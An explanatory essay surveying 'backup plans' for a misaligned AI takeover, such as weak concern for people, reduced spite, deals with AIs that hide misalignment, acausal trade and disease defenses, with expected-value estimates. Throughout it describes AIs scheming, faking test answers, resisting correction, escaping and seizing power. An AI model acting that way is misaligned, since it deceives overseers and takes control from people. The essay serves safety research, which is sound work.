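A few researchers also ask what people could do now to help those who would live under AI rule if efforts to prevent a takeover failed. In Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), Lukas Finnveden calls this a backup plan. Such work would make a misaligned AI more likely to spare people and treat the survivors well, but the AI would still be in charge. Finnveden thinks all his schemes would be significantly worse than building AI that is aligned and accepts correction.

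### What the work could be worth

The value of a backup plan depends on how likely a takeover is and how much better the plan would make the result:

Value of improving the outcome = P(takeover) × (A₂ − A₁)

A₁ is the value of the future after a takeover without the plan, and A₂ is its value with the plan. Prevention gains the whole difference between a human-directed future, H, and an AI-directed one, but only for the takeovers it prevents:

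Value of prevention = cut in P(takeover) × (H − A₁)

Suppose that a takeover is 35% likely and would kill half of humanity. Survivors would live 40 ordinary years, and the AIs would build nothing of value. If there is no takeover, people live 1,400 good years with the help of advanced AI, and the long-run future is worth 100. The table compares a small cut in the chance of takeover with three improvements to the outcome:

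| Result of the work | Long-run value gained | Lives saved | Good years gained per person alive today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover is 34.9% likely instead of 35% | 0.1 | 4.1 million | 1.4 |
| A takeover kills 49% of people instead of 50% | Almost none | 28.7 million | 0.14 |
| 1% chance that survivors live 1,400 good years instead of 40 ordinary ones | Almost none | None | 2.4 |
| 1% chance that the AIs build a civilization worth 30 instead of 0 | 0.1 | None | None |

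To matter much to a longtermist, a backup plan has to change what AIs do with the rest of the universe, because having more or happier human survivors adds almost nothing on that view. For someone who counts lives, lowering the death toll by one percentage point is worth seven times as much as the cut in the chance of takeover. For someone who counts good years, the cut is worth ten times as much as the lower death toll, because people would live very long lives without a takeover, while the extra survivors of one would get only 40 years. On that measure, improving how survivors live could matter more than increasing their number.

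The table doesn't show how hard these changes would be to make. That depends on the proposal and on which of Greenblatt's three routes to death it addresses: the AIs' industrial expansion, killing that helps them win, or an active wish to harm people.

### Giving AIs a weak concern for people

Finnveden would like misaligned AIs to care enough about humans to give them a small utopia, even if the AIs used most of the universe for their own goals. He thinks an AI could watch people to make sure they never competed with it, using few resources and without interfering much with their happiness.

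How an AI would treat people depends on what it cares about as well as how much it cares. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources. Keeping their bodies alive would take more, and preserving Earth would take still more, though probably less than a billionth. An AI with the weakest concern for people might therefore boil the oceans and keep them in a shelter. In Finnveden's version, the AI would care about people getting what they themselves want, which would rule out a shelter that its residents hated.

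Developers could train an AI on examples of treating people well, but they can't easily show it a realistic situation in which humans have already lost control. The training might therefore improve its behavior only in cases like those they tested. Finnveden proposes studying which traits language models acquire under different kinds of training and which carry over to unfamiliar situations. He doubts that training could produce anything as complex as human values without a highly targeted search, but thinks simple traits, such as some desire for humans to do well, might be common under some methods. A company could also train several models under somewhat different conditions and release the one with the best traits. He calls this a "hail-mary effort" because the models might work out what the tests were for and fake their answers.

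There is some evidence that training in one situation can change behavior in others. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, explains this with the idea of a persona, a collection of traits that tend to occur together in the text a model learns from. Training that brings out a few of these traits can bring out the rest. In several experiments, models trained on narrow sets of bad examples became misaligned much more broadly. In another, a model trained to be honest on a limited set of examples was also honest in situations it had not seen.

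A little training in kindness toward weaker beings might spread in the same way. But none of these models had power over anyone, and an AI that is kind as an assistant might not be kind as a ruler. The center also acknowledges that superintelligent AIs may have personas unlike anything human, and that personas may stop being a good guide as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior.

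Finnveden also suggests giving AIs a reason to reciprocate by taking their welfare seriously. An AI that had absorbed a human sense of justice might be better disposed toward people who had done this than toward people who had been indifferent. Taking AI welfare seriously would not influence an AI without that sense of justice, but it would be worth doing anyway if AIs turn out to have welfare.

A weak concern would mainly prevent deaths from industrial expansion, since sparing people then takes so little. It would not stop an AI from killing people to improve its chance of winning, or outweigh a strong wish to harm them. If it prevented every death from expansion, Greenblatt's figures would still leave a chance of extinction of

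1 − (0.96 × 0.95) ≈ 9%

instead of about 22%. Expected deaths after a takeover would fall from around 50% of humanity to around 30%. With a 35% chance of takeover, that is a gain of 574 million lives in expectation. No training method is likely to achieve all of it, but even a hundredth would save more lives than the cut of 0.1 percentage points in the table. Greenblatt thinks that making human survival one of the AI's top priorities could also greatly reduce deaths from the other two routes, but that is much closer to solving alignment.

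### Avoiding spite and vengefulness

Some researchers would start by making sure that AIs don't want to hurt anyone. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. It might want to frustrate everyone, only members of a certain group, or only those it thinks have wronged it. An AI that punishes cheating only to deter further cheating is not spiteful in this sense.

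Spite could develop because it helps an AI score well in training. If developers keep whichever AI does best against the others, harming a rival works as well as improving its own performance. A reputation for spite can also make an AI's threats more believable, so that others give in. AIs might copy vengeful behavior from people, or learn a reasonable habit of punishment and apply it too widely.

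Macé and colleagues give an example from game theory. Suppose AIs learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no AI betrays another during training, they never carry out the punishment, so they never learn that it is too harsh. After release, the first betrayal could trigger the punishment. Human revenge may have similar origins. It probably evolved to deter attacks, but people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

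The proposed remedies are fairly simple. Developers could judge AIs by their own scores rather than by whether they beat others, reward them for helping other agents, and replace games that one side must lose with tasks that teach the same skills. They could also remove examples of vengeful behavior from the data an AI imitates. But developers still need a way to distinguish spite from sensible deterrence, and evidence that the changes don't make AIs much less capable.

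The changes could also backfire, because misaligned rivals might offer an aligned AI worse deals if it seemed less likely to retaliate. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, because rivals may not know how the AI was trained or may already have committed to a strategy. The effect also wouldn't apply if the AI were misaligned, which is when they think the work would matter most. They consider reducing spite only moderately more likely to do good than harm overall.

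The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* describes a shift in the group's work from measuring such traits to understanding how they emerge. The work now also covers sadism and other motives for causing suffering outside a conflict. The center would prefer a misaligned AI to be indifferent to people rather than malicious.

In Greenblatt's estimates, active wishes to kill cause extinction in only 4% of takeovers, so removing them would not lower the death toll much. Less spite could also mean fewer deaths in wars between AIs, since spite makes AIs less averse to fighting and makes winning more rewarding to them. But the main benefit would be preventing outcomes worse than death. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AIs which took over would fill the cosmic endowment with suffering ten times as bad as a good human future is good. Reducing that chance to 0.9% would raise A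 by 1 and be worth 0.35 to a longtermist. Cutting the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points would be worth 0.11, about a third as much. Reducing spite is therefore one of the few backup plans that could compete with preventing takeover on a longtermist view even if the AIs built nothing good.

### Making and keeping agreements with AIs

Most proposals for deals with AIs aim to prevent a takeover. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that hide their aims but have less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. More capable AIs with different aims will probably replace them soon. Such an AI might do better by accepting payment to help humans, for example by revealing that it is misaligned. AIs can't enforce contracts in court, so a foundation with human trustees would hold the money and spend it on the AI's behalf. The AI would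 receive most of the payment only after people had better tools for checking whether it had done what it agreed to do.

An agreement could affect how AIs treat people if neither side was sure of winning. Finnveden imagines a time when misaligned AIs have escaped and could plausibly seize full control, but humans can still fight back. Both sides might then prefer a settlement to a war. A settlement could prevent the killing an AI would otherwise do to win, whereas a weak concern for people would not. Greenblatt doesn't count such a settlement as a takeover if the AI largely keeps to it, so in his estimates it would lower the chance of takeover.

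Humans would have no way to enforce a deal with an AI after it took over. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* says a deal might include a promise not to kill people, but notes that this seems impossible to verify. Redwood Research hopes an early AI would keep its word because it would be paid only if humans stayed in control. An AI that had taken over would not have that reason, so a deal would protect people only if the AI valued keeping its promises or cared what others would think if it broke them.

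AIs also have reason to distrust humans, who control what AIs see and often deceive them in tests. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Finnveden discusses when developers should avoid lying so that AIs can believe their offers. Transformer describes a proposal for companies to mark genuine offers with a credible "honest" tag and compensate AIs they deceive in safety tests. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends focusing on deals that both sides can verify and complete soon, since these don't depend on what humans do decades from now.

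Researchers have tried this on a small scale. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave the model Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, in some cases offering to donate up to $4,000 to causes it chose. It accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and they paid the money. But offering the donation changed its behavior no more than offering to take its objections to Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The result suggests that an AI may respond to a chance to object, but it is little evidence of whether an AI that could seize power would accept a payment instead.

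Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests training AIs to dislike gambling with resources, so that they prefer a modest but likely payment to a small chance of ruling the world. Roughly, such an AI would cooperate if it thought it was more likely to be paid than to win a rebellion. It would accept a deal if it gave payment a 60% chance and rebellion a 30% chance, but it would rebel if it was 99% sure of winning. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving AIs harmless things they want when this costs little, to avoid needless conflict, but this too would stop working once AIs were far more powerful than people.

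Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* contains a rare attempt to put a number on any of this. He imagines a leading AI company that promises 10% of its shares for payments to AIs, and multiplies five guesses:

- a 15% chance that the promise persuades an AI to cooperate
- a factor of 50%, because some other AI might have cooperated anyway
- a reduction of 17 percentage points in the chance of takeover if an AI cooperates
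- a 20% chance that AIs are misaligned and hide it in the first place
- a factor of 55%, because people might discover the misalignment without a deal

15% × 50% × 17% × 20% × 55% ≈ 0.14 percentage points

Finnveden warns against taking the result at face value, but it provides a benchmark for other backup plans. If a takeover would kill half of humanity, reducing the chance of one by 0.14 percentage points saves 5.7 million lives in expectation. At his usual estimate of about a 20% chance of takeover, a plan that only made takeovers less deadly would need to lower the average death toll from 50% to 49.65% of humanity to save as many.

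Deals could also make things worse. If a company paid $5,000 for evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme and keep the evidence to sell. Critics worry that AIs skilled at manipulation would outwit the people negotiating with them, or that individual researchers would start making bargains on their own. Finnveden opposes using threats or punishment to make AIs behave well because he fears this would lead "down a very dark road".

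### Encouraging cooperation with distant civilizations

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them as part of a trade with aliens or with civilizations it could never contact. Finnveden thinks it reasonably likely that a trade of this kind would save humanity, and suggests making AIs more inclined to trade in this way.

One version is called evidential cooperation in large worlds. If the universe is big enough, it contains many agents that reason much like the AI. If the AI decides to help others achieve their aims, that is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are deciding the same, and some of them will be helping with the AI's aims. An AI would find this persuasive only if it judges actions by what they are evidence for (evidential decision theory). If it considers only what its actions cause (causal decision theory), agents it can never affect give it no reason to cooperate.

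Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, doubts that either theory is uniquely rational. If neither is, a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily adopt the more cooperative theory just by thinking harder, and training might influence which one it ended up with. Other traits could help too. An AI would be easier to reward if distant civilizations could easily satisfy its aims, and it would give up less by sharing resources if it gained little from having more of them.

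Besides helping some humans survive, these traits could matter to a longtermist because trade might lead the AI to use the galaxies in ways people would consider good, if some distant civilizations share human values. A 1% chance of raising the value of the AI's civilization from 0 to 30 would be worth as much as the 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of takeover. But nobody has observed such a trade or knows what distant civilizations would ask for. They might not care about humans in particular if they could trade for a trillion other happy beings instead.

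An AI that responds to what others want may also be easier to threaten, since someone might try to influence it by threatening to hurt people it cares about. Finnveden suggests experiments with surrogate goals, which are harmless goals that an AI adopts in addition to its existing ones to draw threats away from them. For example, an AI that cares about people could also come to care that nobody ever builds a certain useless statue, strongly enough that opponents would threaten to build the statue instead of hurting people. If bargaining then failed, the opponents would build the statue and nobody would be hurt. Researchers could test whether current language models can adopt such goals and keep them when they design successors. However, a surrogate goal helps only if opponents believe the AI really has it.

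### Limiting deaths while AIs fight for power

Some backup plans would reduce deaths before any AI takes over. Greenblatt notes that a large number of rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from causing mass deaths, perhaps through a pandemic. He doesn't say how to reduce these deaths, but better defenses against engineered diseases are an obvious way.

Such defenses would probably help most against weaker AIs, which would be less able to get around them and might have more reason to kill many people. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a failed takeover attempt would release a disease that killed 5% of humanity. Defenses that halved the death toll would save 20.5 million lives in expectation, five times as many as cutting the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points. They would also save lives in pandemics unrelated to AI.

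A negotiated settlement could also save people in this period, and an AI that still needed human allies might limit the killing. None of this would protect survivors once the AI no longer needed anyone.

### Preserving people or records of them

An AI that cared only very slightly about people might store scans of their brains instead of keeping them alive. People could prepare for this by preserving brains, or detailed records of individuals, in places likely to survive a takeover. An AI that was too busy or indifferent to save anyone at the time might restore them later, when that would take a negligible share of its resources. This idea is less developed than the others, and it works only if preservation keeps enough information to restore a person, which no one has shown.

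Storing a record of someone doesn't bring them back to life. The MIRI employee who thought storage about 50% likely saw almost no chance that it would lead to a flourishing human civilization. If 1% of people were preserved and an AI restored them in 1% of takeovers, an average of one person in 10,000 would live again after a takeover. With a 35% chance of takeover, the expected number is about 287,000 people, assuming they would otherwise have died. Records could also let a cruel AI copy people and mistreat the copies, so people should be able to refuse to leave a record.

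The proposals differ most in which deaths they could prevent:

| Proposal | Deaths from industrial expansion | Killing that helps AIs win | Active wish to harm people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak concern for people | Could prevent most | Little effect | Little effect |
| Avoiding spite | Little effect | Could make wars between AIs less likely | Could prevent many |
| Agreements with AIs | Little effect unless the AI keeps its promises | Could help before either side has won | Little effect |
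| Distant cooperation | Could prevent many | Little effect | Might help, or might invite threats |
| Defenses against disease | None | Could help, especially against weaker AIs | Little effect |
| Preserving people or records | Might reverse a few | Might reverse a few | Could make the harm worse |

### When concern for people goes wrong

An AI that cares about people in a distorted way might treat them worse than one that doesn't care at all. The commenter who gave only a 10–15% chance of an AI caring about humans "even a little bit" also guessed that, if an AI took over with some human-related goal, it would usually simulate crude humans who praised its work all day. The commenter put this at 99% of such cases but admitted to making up the number. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that flourishing people will exist only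 if superintelligences care about exactly that.

Human treatment of animals shows how this could happen. People spend far more than a millionth of their resources on protecting animals, but much more on farming them. Kindness between humans may also be a poor guide to how an AI would treat humans. People learned to care for one another well partly because those they cared for badly could complain or resist, and humans under AI rule would have little power to do either.

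Some outcomes of an AI's distorted concern for humans would be no worse than extinction for the people now alive. If an AI killed everyone and then simulated crude figures that felt nothing, the simulation would hurt nobody further. The serious danger is that the AI would keep real people alive, or create new ones, and make them suffer.

For someone who values people alive today, the objection comes down to how likely each result is. Suppose an AI would otherwise kill everyone, and training it to care would create a 10% chance of long, good lives and a 2% chance of equally long and intense suffering. If suffering counts the same as happiness, the training is clearly worthwhile. If suffering counts five times as much, the gain disappears, because

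10% − (5 × 2%) = 0

Longtermists should be much more cautious. A human remnant worth a billionth of a good human future adds 0.0000001 to A. If a distorted concern could fill the cosmic endowment with suffering ten times as bad as that future is good, a one-in-ten-billion chance of that outcome would cancel the benefit. No one could show that a training method was that safe. So on this view, saving a remnant is not a good enough reason to give AIs a concern for people, although making the AIs' civilization better as a whole might be.

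One reply is to work on making AIs less spiteful first. If that succeeds, an AI may still kill people out of indifference, but it is less likely to torment them. Finnveden also emphasizes what people want by their own lights. Training for that goal would exclude many of the worst distortions, though the training might not achieve it. Researchers could test for distortions by giving models choices in which pleasing people, keeping them alive and respecting their wishes require different actions. But a model might fake its answers, and good answers from a weak model may not show what a much stronger one would do.

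### If the training works, why not prevent the takeover?

Developers who could give an AI a lasting concern for people might also be able to stop it from wanting to take over. Finnveden responds that willingness to accept correction may be unusually hard to produce, because an AI that wants almost anything has a reason to resist being changed. A lack of spite isn't necessarily as hard to produce.

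Stastny gives several reasons why a misaligned AI's other traits might still be open to influence. AIs with many different ultimate aims could behave well in training only to gain power later, so training may leave many details of those aims undecided. An AI's hidden aims may also depend on some of the same internal mechanisms as its good behavior, in which case training one would change the other. Some goals are compatible. For example, an AI that wants paperclips could make them red to please someone who likes red things. Lying about every preference is also risky, so an AI might hide only the ones that matter most to it.

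Stastny and colleagues also gave language models a hidden flaw. Ordinary safety training barely changed it, but teaching the models a less harmful way to fail made it less dangerous. This is encouraging, although the researchers had planted the flaw themselves. Stastny suspects that repeatedly restoring the flaw would teach a model to resist the treatment, and is unsure whether the result shows only that backup plans can work or also that fuller alignment is possible.

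Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* applies a related idea to AIs that learn to cheat for high scores. If flawed training will produce a misaligned motive anyway, developers could try to make that motive a harmless wish for reward rather than a desire for long-term power. Success would also make takeover less likely, so a backup plan can sometimes be a form of prevention too.

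The objection is still partly right, because concern for people would probably prevent some takeovers, leaving fewer in which it could help. Suppose training succeeds in half of all AIs. Those that care about people take over 10% of the time, and the rest 60% of the time. The overall chance of takeover is then 35%, but the AI cares about people in only 14% of takeovers:

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ 0.35 ≈ 14%

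In this example, the main benefit is the drop in the chance of takeover from 60% to 35%. *The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) discusses how an AI's character affects both the chance of takeover and what superintelligence would do. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI's character could make a takeover better or worse, but that most of the benefit of work on AI character would come in worlds where AI is aligned with the intended character.

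### Complacency

Talk of good treatment after a takeover could make a takeover seem acceptable. A company might take more risks if its staff expected survivors to live in a small utopia, and governments might see less reason to stop it. Work on backup plans could also take researchers' time away from prevention. In the discussion of *AI character is a big deal*, a critic who considers alignment quite hard complained of a "missing mood" and thought it was probably better to work on buying time. A defender replied that people could reasonably work on character on the assumption that alignment would not be too difficult. That reply doesn't justify work on backup plans, which matter most if alignment fails.

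The harm from complacency could easily exceed the benefit. If a plan lowered the average death toll of a takeover from 50% to 49%, but careless decisions raised the chance of takeover from 35% to about 35.7%, the plan would save no lives overall. For a longtermist, an increase in the chance of takeover of one part in three billion would cancel the value of saving a small human remnant.

Nobody seems to have measured whether backup plans make people careless. People who install smoke alarms don't usually stop caring about fires, but an AI company can make money by going faster and might welcome an excuse. Advocates can reduce this danger by saying, as Finnveden does, that the outcome they are planning for is much worse than avoiding takeover. They should also avoid calling any plan a guarantee, and companies shouldn't be able to use such plans to justify accepting a higher chance of takeover.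 This objection applies least to defenses against disease, which are useful whatever happens with AI and don't depend on the AI's good will.

### Whether anyone could make it work

The hardest objection to answer may be that nobody knows how today's training will affect a superintelligence. Macé and colleagues consider two ways an AI's aims might form. In the first, an AI picks up rough motives early in training that later harden into a lasting goal, so developers would have to predict both the early motives and the goal they would become. In the second, the early history hardly matters, and the AI's aims depend on what the training rewards and which kinds of goals the system learns most easily. Rewarding less harmful behavior might still help, unless such systems tend to become schemers whatever developers reward.

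Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone could make a misaligned AI less spiteful, but they don't think current knowledge rules it out, and some of the measures would take little effort. Stastny is also very uncertain about which traits would be good to give a misaligned AI. A successful method would be no use if it produced the wrong trait. Avoiding spite seems safer than changing an AI's decision theory, since it is much easier to see why a spiteful ruler would be bad.

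A plan that is unlikely to succeed can still be worth funding if it is cheap enough. Judged by lives saved, a project that would lower the death toll of a takeover by one percentage point if it worked needs a 14% chance of success to match a cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of takeover. If it cost a hundredth as much, a 0.14% chance would be enough. Removing a few vengeful examples from training data might meet that standard, while a large research program to make AIs care about people would need better evidence.

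The case for this work is weaker for longtermists, except where it might prevent vast suffering or improve what AIs do with the galaxies. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* raises the possibility that influencing worlds where humans lose control matters almost as much as keeping control, or more, but its "historically very unstable" best guess was that it matters less. Finnveden's favorite project, research on how training shapes an AI's traits, avoids some of this uncertainty because it could help with alignment as well as with backup plans. He guesses that the chance to influence many other valuable traits makes this research more exciting by a factor closer to three than to a hundred.
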